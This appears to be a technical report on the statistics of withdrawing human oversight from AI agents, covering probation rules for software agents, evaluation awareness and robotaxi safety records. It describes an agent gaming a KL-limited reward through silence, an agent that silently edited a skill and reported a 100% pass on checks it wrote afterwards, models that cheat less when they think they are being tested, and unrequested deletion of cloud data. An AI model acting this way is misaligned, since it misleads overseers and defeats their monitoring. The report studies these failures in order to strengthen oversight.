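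With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral assigned a higher probability to further silence. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agent and student both fell silent only part of the time. A budget of 10 nats permits behaviour that the model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly ignore remarks like "I didn't want to bother you", so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model.

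Another language model compared transcripts and chose the original Mixtral teacher's over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 84.7%. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the average divergence per token was lower. Operators who monitor only the divergence per token would think the longer conversations were safer.

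The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an optimiser can push a learned model into a simple pattern that the people it imitates would hardly ever follow. The pattern here was silence, which is a mild failure. The theorem also relies on the most rewarding policies being generally simple, which the experiment does not show.

Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator as the model. At the level crossing, it assigns zero probability to driving across as long as the true mentor-model is in its top set, so the agent cannot take that action under any finite limit. They describe the new rule as "Don't do anything I *might*n't do". The rule may also exclude useful actions that no mentor has taken, which restricts how far the agent can surpass its mentors. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving an interrupted run a value of zero, so that the agent refuses to act only when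 its limit requires it.

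## Promotion rules for software agents: what a clean probation record shows

Agents built on language models have no proofs like Kosoy's or Cohen and Hutter's, so a company that wants to stop checking such an agent's work has to rely on its record. The obvious method is to watch the agent for a while and trust it if little goes wrong. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) turns this method into an explicit rule, so we can calculate which agents it would promote.

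### The four tiers

In Weber and Taneja's scheme, an agent gains independence one skill at a time. It might send invoices without approval while a human still approves its letters to customers. Each skill starts at the lowest of four tiers.

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 (observe only) | watch people work, without producing anything | guides what the agent infers |
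| L0 (sandbox) | write isolated drafts | reviews every output |
| L1 (draft) | prepare outputs for real use | approves each output before it takes effect |
| L2 (autonomous) | act alone under continuous monitoring | steps in only for exceptions |

A human can admit the agent to L0 after an observation period. For the two later promotions, the system divides the agent's outputs into successive windows of N. It computes a correction rate for each window, which is the share of outputs that a human had to correct. The skill moves up a tier only if all of these conditions hold:

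- The correction rate in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
- Enough outputs in the window pass a quality threshold. This applies only if the company has a validated program for scoring them.
- A human authorises the promotion.

The rule specifies only one number, the gap of three windows. Weber and Taneja leave N, the correction limit and the quality thresholds as symbols for each company to fill in.

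Monitoring continues at L2. Software scores the outputs on six dimensions, such as whether they give a realistic next step. The system demotes a skill automatically if its correction rate rises above another limit, or if its inputs look too unfamiliar. To regain its tier, the skill has to pass the whole test again and get a new authorisation. A demoted skill therefore needs the mentor again. If the mentor has left for good, nobody can approve its outputs, so the skill stops, like the cautious imitator under its first fallback.

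The correction rate also measures something different at L2. Humans review every output at the two lower tiers but only the exceptions at L2, so an error that raises no alarm isn't counted, and the rate can fall after promotion even if the agent hasn't improved. Random audits would fix this, but slowly. If humans check 1% of outputs and the agent gets 0.2% of all outputs wrong, they will find on average one error for every 50,000 outputs the agent produces.

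Weber and Taneja's pilot tested the scoring but not the promotion rule. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and a language model gave all the scores. When the requests moved to a new topic, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for realistic next steps fell to 0.770 and the score for staying within safe limits fell to 0.870. An alarm based only on the average might have missed this change. The system then switched to another way of composing answers, which brought the average back to 0.957. The pilot reports no confidence intervals, so we can't tell how much of the differences is noise.

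### Three divided by n

Suppose each output has the same chance p of containing an error, independently of the others. The chance of n clean outputs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p is above 3/n, this chance is below 5%, so statisticians use 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit on the error rate after n clean trials.

| Clean outputs | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors in the next 10,000 outputs at that rate |
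|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

If one error in a million would be too many, the company needs about three million clean outputs before it can dismiss the reviewer on this basis. The limit is weaker still when the outputs depend on each other. If 3,000 outputs went to 30 customers who each sent 100 nearly identical requests, the record is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the limit on the error rate for 30 trials is 9.5%.

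If every error rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start, the chance that an agent with n clean outputs will produce m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This is just over one half when m equals n. After 3,000 clean outputs, the chance of another 3,000 is therefore about 50%, and the chance of another 30,000 is 9%. A company can be 95% sure of only about the next 158. The odds of a missed query under the 1/t schedule follow the same pattern. A company with good reasons to expect a low error rate can look further ahead, but its extra confidence comes from those reasons, not from the record.

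OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a much larger record of this kind. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had Astra redo the last turn of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. A monitoring program then rated the results for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. It flagged 34 at severity 3, which includes deleting cloud data without asking, and none at severity 4, which means misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the upper limit for severity 4 is about one task in 18,000, or 55 in a million.

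### Repeated looks

The figures above assume that the company decides in advance when to look at the record. An agent with a 5% error rate has a 36% chance of getting through a window of 20 outputs without an error. If the company keeps checking until it sees a clean window, this agent has a 99% chance of passing within the first ten. Even an agent with a 13.9% error rate, which has only a 5% chance of passing any one window, has a 40% chance of passing at least one in ten.

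Weber and Taneja's first condition, that the correction rate must have fallen, is meant to detect real improvement. It makes lucky promotions rarer, but it has a stranger effect on good agents. The next table, derived here from their conditions, uses N = 20 and a correction limit of zero, leaves out the scoring program, and assumes that the reviewer catches every error and that a human always authorises the promotion.

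| Error rate | Chance that a window is clean | Chance of passing a single check | Chance of passing at least once in ten windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 23% | 89% |
| 1% | 82% | 15% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2% | 13% |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

To pass, an agent needs a clean window now and at least one error three windows ago. The agent with a 5% error rate therefore does better than the one with 0.1%. A flawless agent stays in the sandbox forever because its correction rate can't fall below zero. A looser correction limit would change the other figures but would not help the flawless agent. The simplest fix is to drop the first condition and replace the second with a test that stays valid when results are checked repeatedly.

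Such a test can work like a bet that the agent's error rate is below 5%. The company starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, after each clean output and by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, after each error. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 1% error rate divided by its probability at a 5% error rate. On average, the score stays level if the true rate is 5% and falls if the rate is higher. In either case, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. This bound follows from Ville's inequality, which also limits how far the pessimistic agent's belief in the true environment can fall.

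If the company promotes the agent when the score reaches 20, it can look after every output for as many years as it likes. An agent whose error rate never drops below 5% still has at most a 5% chance of promotion. The cost is modest:

- A clean run has to last 73 outputs, compared with 59 for a company that commits itself to a single look.
- Each error sets the agent back by 39 clean outputs.
- An agent with a 1% error rate needs about 120 outputs on average.

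The guarantee fails if the company resets the score to 1 whenever the agent does badly, because each reset gives a bad agent another chance. The guarantee also applies to only one skill at a time. If an agent has 100 skills and an error rate of 5% in each, the company may promote five skills on average.

### What the record leaves out

All these calculations count errors, whereas Weber and Taneja's rule counts corrections. If a reviewer notices only one error in five, an agent with a 5% error rate appears to have a 1% rate. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped reading carefully. They recommend seeded checks, in which the company plants errors to see if the reviewer finds them. A few planted errors are not enough, because a reviewer who finds all of ten may still miss up to 26% in the long run, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. The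 agent's real errors may also be harder to spot than the planted ones.

A clean probation record can also understate the risk of failure if the agent could query a mentor. Suppose that over 10,000 steps, the agent queried on 2% and acted alone on the other 9,800 without a failure. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate per step. But suppose the agent would have failed on a tenth of the steps where it queried. Its overall failure rate without a mentor is then 0.2%, more than six times the limit. The limit implies at least a 74% chance of getting through the next 1,000 steps without a failure, but the real chance is 14%.

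The 3/n limit is correct for the steps on which the agent chose to act alone. The hardest steps are missing from that sample because the mentor handled them, and the agent will face them once the mentor is withdrawn. An agent that is good at knowing when to ask will have an especially clean record, because the mentor handled nearly all the steps on which the agent might have failed.

The operators can repair the record by having the agent commit, before the mentor answers, to the action its fallback would take after withdrawal. In the example, they would find about 20 failures in 200 intended actions, which puts the failure rate on queried steps between roughly 6% and 15%. If they found none, the upper limit on that rate would be 1.5%. Because queries make up only 2% of all steps, this would add 0.03 percentage points to the overall limit, so 200 well-recorded queries can provide as much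 evidence as the 9,800 steps between them.

However, the agent never carries out its intended action, so nobody sees what would have followed. The mentor's action puts the run back on course, as an expert's occasional help does in DAgger's mixed runs, so a wrong choice that would have led to five more wrong choices counts only once. The operators also have to judge each disagreement with the mentor, because more than one action may be right.

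OpenAI's replay of past tasks has the same limitation, since Astra redid only the last turn of each conversation. Another language model simulated the responses of the software tools Astra called. A third model compared the replays with the original records and misidentified the replay as the original 42.6% of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, the figure would have been 50%.

Sometimes the record belongs to a different version of the skill from the one the company meant to test. *AEVAL* (2026) describes an agent trying out a new skill, which was a set of instructions written by developers. The first run failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent silently edited the skill, ran it again and reported a 100% pass, on checks it had written after seeing the corrected output. The better an agent is at fixing things, the more defects of this kind it can hide. *AEVAL*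 therefore gives the grading to a separate agent, which sees only the outputs and a transcript of the run. During probation, a company would also need to log every change the agent makes to its own instructions and start counting again after each one.

### Situations that have not come up yet

Even an accurate failure rate applies only to the mix of situations in which operators measured it. A longer probation includes more kinds of situation, and the record gives some indication of how many have not yet appeared.

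Suppose the operators sort 10,000 steps by kind of situation and find 120 kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next step presents a new kind is 120/10,000, or 1.2%. To see why, imagine shuffling the steps into a random order. The last step presents a new kind only if that kind occurs nowhere else in the record, which is true of 120 of the 10,000 steps.

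The estimate depends on how the operators define a kind. If they treat every customer message as unique, all 10,000 kinds occur once and the estimate is 100%. If they distinguish only refunds from complaints, the estimate is zero, even though the first refund request on behalf of a customer who has died may be very different from the others. A useful definition would separate situations that call for different actions, but operators often don't know which differences matter in new situations.

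To forecast further ahead, the operators need more than the kinds that occurred once. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, begin with a naturalist named Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Good and Toulmin's formula from 1956 estimates how many new species he would find in another two years by alternately adding and subtracting these numbers:

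118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

For a future period t times as long as the past one, the formula multiplies the first number by t, the second by t², the third by t³, and so on. It works well when t is at most 1. When t = 2, which means another four years in Malaya, the later terms dominate the result. The formula then predicts 8,388 new species from the 435 in Corbet's table, but it predicts minus 188,220 if we leave out the table's last column.

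Orlitsky and colleagues control the series by cutting it off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs. They prove that this gives useful forecasts up to a multiple of the record's length, and that the multiple grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number of observations. In general, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Doubling the multiple requires squaring the number of observations, so the operators would need to extend their record from 10,000 steps to 100 million.

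The usable range may be shorter in practice. For one version of the method, ignoring constants, the typical error is n^(−1/(2t)) times the largest possible number of new kinds. With n = 10,000, this is 10% when t = 2 and 40% when t = 5. When t exceeds about 6.6, the error is above 50%, and the operators would do as well by always guessing half the maximum. Even 10% is a large error if novelty is rare. When t = 2, the next 20,000 steps could bring up to 20,000 new kinds, so a 10% error is 2,000 kinds. If 120 kinds occurred once in the record, at most about 240 new ones would be expected. The guarantee covers the worst possible distribution, and the method may do far better on an ordinary record, but the operators can't count on that.

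These methods estimate how often new kinds of situation arise, not how the agent will act in them. If each step has a 1.2% chance of bringing a new kind, failures in new situations could add between 0 and 1.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate. This report extends the methods to narrow that range when operators have recorded the agent's intended actions. Each of the 120 kinds that occurred once was new when it occurred. If the agent's intended action was right in all 120 cases, the 3/n rule puts an upper limit of about 2.5% on its failure rate in new situations. Multiplied by the 1.2% chance of a new kind, this adds at most about 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. A company considering dismissing a mentor should therefore grade first encounters separately from the thousands of routine steps.

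All of this requires a stable source of situations, and Orlitsky and colleagues assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. An agent's steps are seldom independent, because what it does today affects what it meets tomorrow. A new law or software update can also change the distribution overnight. Withdrawing the mentor may change it too, for example if customers find out that no human checks refunds any more. As with the pessimistic agent's twin environments, the earlier counts would not reveal the change in advance.

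### Agents that recognise a test

Companies can test the agent on invented examples of rare situations. The results are evidence about real use only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which has become harder to assume as models have become better at recognising tests.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 language models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on how well the models would notice tests without being asked, assuming the models answered honestly.

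Newer models often mention tests unprompted. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. According to OpenAI's report of the results, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true rate of recognition may be higher.

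Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models about starting a war in 32 scenarios. Adding one sentence about an alignment test lowered their average willingness by 13.43 points out of 100, and willingness fell in all 20 models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls these results tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting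 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did.

A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who compared six models on a test of respecting warnings with the same models in similar real coding sessions. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Performance depended on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious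 instructions and that they should therefore ignore the warnings. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real sessions only approximately.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes two beliefs that can skew test results in opposite directions. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it wouldn't do for real, so the test overstates the danger, while a model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than usual, so the test understates it. A company therefore can't correct its results with a fixed safety margin unless it knows which belief the model held and how strongly the model acted on it. Developers don't always publish this information. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal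 states linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found that Anthropic's report gave little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

An agent that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test is the dangerous case for a certificate based on clean tests. If it recognises a share r of n tests, only the other (1 − r)n are evidence about real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − r)n).

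| Share of 3,000 clean tests that the agent recognises | 95% upper limit on its failure rate in real use |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1% |
| 50.6% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 9.5% |
| all | no limit |

If Astra recognized tests only when it said so, the limit would just double. But nobody knows r, and the limit becomes very sensitive to it as r approaches 1. Running more tests of the same sort barely helps. At 99% recognition, the company would need 300,000 clean tests to bring the limit back to 0.1%.

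Probation on real work, as Weber and Taneja propose, avoids much of this because the situations are not invented. But at L1 the agent may be able to tell that a human approves each output, and that approval stops at L2. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment by Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues on ten models, most of them older. The models followed a rule more often when the prompt said that someone might monitor their answers than when it said that nobody would, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. If an agent behaves like this, withdrawal itself changes its conduct, and no number of outputs produced under approval can show by how much.

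A company can reduce this risk during probation by randomly choosing some outputs to release without approval and checking them afterwards. UniIntervene++ does something similar when its scheduler briefly withholds help from the robot. If the agent can't tell which outputs were chosen, and the company counts only those, the 3/n rule applies to something close to unsupervised work. This method is suitable only where the company can undo the agent's mistakes. After the mentor leaves, the agent must still be unable to tell whether an output will go out without approval, which is difficult if it can read company email and learn that its reviewer has changed jobs.

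## Robotaxis without a safety driver: withdrawal in practice

When companies began testing self-driving cars on public roads, a trained driver sat behind the wheel and took over if something was about to go wrong. This safety driver is a mentor who can also step in unasked, like the human who vetoed moves in the Atari experiments. Companies have since removed the driver from thousands of taxis, long before anyone could show statistically that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. They kept staff in remote centres to answer queries the cars send.

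### Three stages in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026. A manufacturer must go through the stages in order, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

| Stage | Who is in the driver's seat | Test miles needed to move on (cars) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | a safety driver | 50,000 |
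| Driverless testing | nobody | another 50,000 |
| Commercial deployment | nobody | 25,000 for a major change, such as a new area |

For heavy trucks, the first two figures are ten times as high. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), 200,000 of the million test miles required for trucks must be driven in California.

Before the driver leaves, the company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle and its operation are safe. To deploy commercially, it must report the past year's collisions, hard braking and immobilised cars, and describe how a car comes to a controlled stop when its system fails. The DMV must then be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define, as Covington points out. Waymo and Cruise, the companies in the events below, received their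 first driverless testing permits under earlier rules, in 2018 and 2020 respectively.

The withdrawal of a safety driver is reversible. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* allows the department to shrink a fleet, restrict where it drives or put a human back in the car. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the ban lasts until Waymo shows it has taken effective action. Waymo's taxis still run on surface streets.

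### 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. If the chance of a failure in any one mile is F, the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence C is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That figure comes from solving the exact form of the 3/n rule for n, the number of miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the cars would need about 435 million miles to meet the same standard. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if that rate is close to the human one.

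California's requirement of 50,000 test miles can catch a very bad system, but most of the evidence for safety must come from the safety case. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash. The rules also allow crashes during the test miles, as long as the company reports them.

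Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously when Kalra and Paddock wrote. By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to the company. Even if the cars had caused no deaths in that distance, the 95% upper limit on their death rate would be about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate.

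Less severe harm is much easier to measure because it is more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than four million injury-free miles would show a rate no worse than that. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities, and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The comparison is the company's own and depends on its choice of human benchmark, but the differences are large. It is better evidence than the raw count in Land Line, which attributes 536 of California's 572 driverless-car crashes in 2026 to Waymo. That count omits mileage and includes every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it.

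### One safe stretch supports the next

If nobody can prove a low death rate beforehand, a company can still seek a weaker guarantee, such as 95% confidence that the next year will pass without an accident. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much future operation a given amount of past safe operation supports. A small fleet runs first, and if it has no mishaps, its record justifies a longer period of operation, which can then justify a still longer one.

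The calculation must start from a prior belief. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend all of those numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two and makes worst-case assumptions about the rest. In the simplest version, the assessor states only P, the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault.

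Let k be the length of the next stretch divided by the length of the past one. If there is a fault, let x be the chance that it would have stayed hidden so far. Then the chance of a mishap in the next stretch is at most the largest value, over all x between 0 and 1, of

(1 − P) × (x − x^(1+k)) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

Suppose an assessor was 90% sure that a fleet had no fault, the fleet has since driven a million miles without a mishap, and the company wants to drive five million more. The worst case is a fault that causes a mishap about every 2.7 million miles. Such a fault had a 69% chance of causing no mishap in the first million miles and has an 84% chance of causing one in the next five million. The clean million miles reduce the probability that it exists from 10% to 7.1%, so the chance of a mishap is 84% of 7.1%, or 6%. A more frequent fault would probably have caused a mishap already,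 and a rarer one would be less likely to cause one in the next five million miles.

Bishop and colleagues give the starting belief needed for 95% confidence in the next stretch.

| Next stretch, as a multiple of the past one | Belief that there is no fault |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

If the assessor is 92% sure that the fleet has no fault, one million miles without a mishap support the next five million. Those six million support another 30 million, and those 36 million support another 180 million. However many miles the fleet drives, its chance of ever having a mishap is at most 8%, because it is 92% likely to have no fault. Most of the confidence therefore comes from the 92%, which the company had to justify before the first mile. If the assessor were only 50% sure, a million mishap-free miles would support just 200,000 more.

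A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. With a constant fleet and k = 5, one clean year supports the next five. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, one clean year supports only about 1.45 more, because the fleet drives more each year. Five clean years of steady growth would support about 7.2 more, but a sudden fourfold increase in production would cut that to 4.5.

Few people would give much weight to the belief that the software driving a taxi on public roads has no faults. Bishop and colleagues therefore treat a very small accident rate as if it were zero, which works for a short time. In their example, the assessor is 80% sure that accidents happen no more than once in 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence for the next stretch of driving. One accident-free month with one test car then supports three car-months of further driving. The approximation holds for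 about the first million kilometres or until the first accident, whichever comes first, because a single accident disproves the claim that there is no fault. Waymo passed both limits long ago, so its record now has to be judged by crash rates.

### What an update or a new city breaks

All these calculations assume that the chance of failure per mile stays the same, but a software update can change it. Bishop and colleagues note that if an update is certain to do no harm, the miles driven before it still count and at worst make the forecast too pessimistic. But they warn that nobody can assume this with machine learning, where fixing one defect may introduce another.

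The California DMV requires an amended permit for seven changes: a different level of automation, road type, area or vehicle model, a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher, different operating hours, and the removal of a restriction such as one on bad weather. Software updates are not on the list, although the company has to certify that it will make them when safety requires it. A car can therefore keep its permit after the software it was approved with has been replaced, but it needs an amended permit to operate in a new area.

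A new season, like a new city, changes the mix of situations a car meets. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of a winter record carries over to summer in the same city. Adverse conditions make up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones, and the assessor is 90% sure that the car is at least as safe in summer. Under these conditions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. If the car already has 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises the lower limit on confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 summer scenarios from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds very little.

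A company moving from Phoenix to a city with snow would struggle to justify a 90% belief that the new city is no more dangerous. California asks for an updated safety case and 25,000 new test miles for any new area, and the mileage doesn't depend on how different the area is.

The miles may also resemble each other more than the formulas assume. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that if an assessor is unsure whether tests are independent, the most conservative confidence rises with failure-free testing, peaks, and eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures may be a sign that the tests keep repeating the same easy case, as could easily happen with a taxi that has driven the same few streets ten thousand times.

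### October 2023: a pedestrian under the car

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but struck her and came to a stop with her underneath. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Pulling over was the car's fallback after a collision. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car, after which clearing the lane would normally make sense. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on. Under the condition set out in the earlier sections, a fallback must be safe wherever the agent might use it. Staying put would have met that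 condition here, but pulling over did not. On a busy freeway, pulling over could easily be safe and staying put unsafe, and California's current rules still call for companies to describe how a failing car moves out of the traffic lanes where practicable.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It considered the cars unsafe. It also said Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because the department had not at first learned of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. It returned to public roads in 2024 with people behind the wheel. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the taxi business that December.

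In the recall documents, Cruise estimated that the old software could have led to a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about five million miles without a driver. At those rates, a fleet has a 61% to 95% chance of covering that distance without such a collision, so even a clean record up to that evening would have been poor evidence that the fallback was safe. A test designed around a person trapped under the car could have exposed the fault in an afternoon, but only if someone had thought of that scenario.

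### December 2025: everyone asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to the company. Sometimes a car sent a request for remote staff to confirm its assessment of the situation. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars held up already congested traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

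The cars had encountered dark traffic lights before, but not so many at once, and no record of individual cars would have revealed that number. The theorems in the earlier sections concern the number of queries from a single agent whose mentor answers immediately, but a fleet shares its mentors, and a power cut makes every car send them the same query at the same time.

An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose five people serve 1,000 cars and each request takes a minute to answer, so they can handle 300 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car sends one request every ten hours, or 100 an hour across the fleet. Now suppose that during a blackout each moving car sends two an hour. After an hour, about 735 cars are standing still, waiting for an answer. The number levels off at 850, when the 150 cars still moving send 300 requests an hour, as many as the staff can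 answer. Even then, no car sends more than two requests an hour, which would look like a very low rate in a probation record.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. It has since revised its emergency procedures and given the cars information about power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. Part of the remedy was therefore to withdraw the mentor a little further. This clears the queue of confirmation requests, but a car that has misread a junction is now less likely to request a check.

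### The person at the other end of the link

California requires companies that operate driverless cars to keep remote staff. Each car must have a communication link through which it can "seek and receive" help. The company must monitor the link continuously, provide a backup network and explain what the car does if the connection fails. Remote staff must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

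The rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver can operate the car from a distance and, under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, must hold a driving licence and a special permit. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice and can ask it to stop. Waymo describes most of its remote help as advice, which the car does not have to follow. Such advice gives a person less control than the mentor has in the proofs, where the mentor's choice determines the action.

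A state law signed in September 2026 will add further duties by regulating where remote drivers may work and requiring technicians who can go to a stranded car. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that most of the law's requirements take effect in July 2028, including a duty to notify local governments when a failure affects a whole fleet. The law followed a federal letter that described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other first responders.

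The published crash rates therefore describe the car together with its remote staff, its maps, the limits on where it drives and the company's decisions about when to suspend service. This combined record is what matters to a passenger or a pedestrian, but it can't show what would happen if the company cut the car's link to its remote staff. In November 2023, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The same crash rate in a fleet that received no remote assistance would be much stronger evidence that the cars could manage alone.

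Companies could work out how much the remote staff contribute. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers studied each time a safety driver took over, to find out what the car would have done otherwise and whether it would have crashed. The same method would work for requests for remote help if the cars logged their intended actions, as software agents can during probation, and companies simulated the consequences. Companies could also publish how often cars request help, how long they wait and how often the answer changes what they do. Link failures provide some evidence too, but if the car responds by pulling over and waiting, they test only its fallback.
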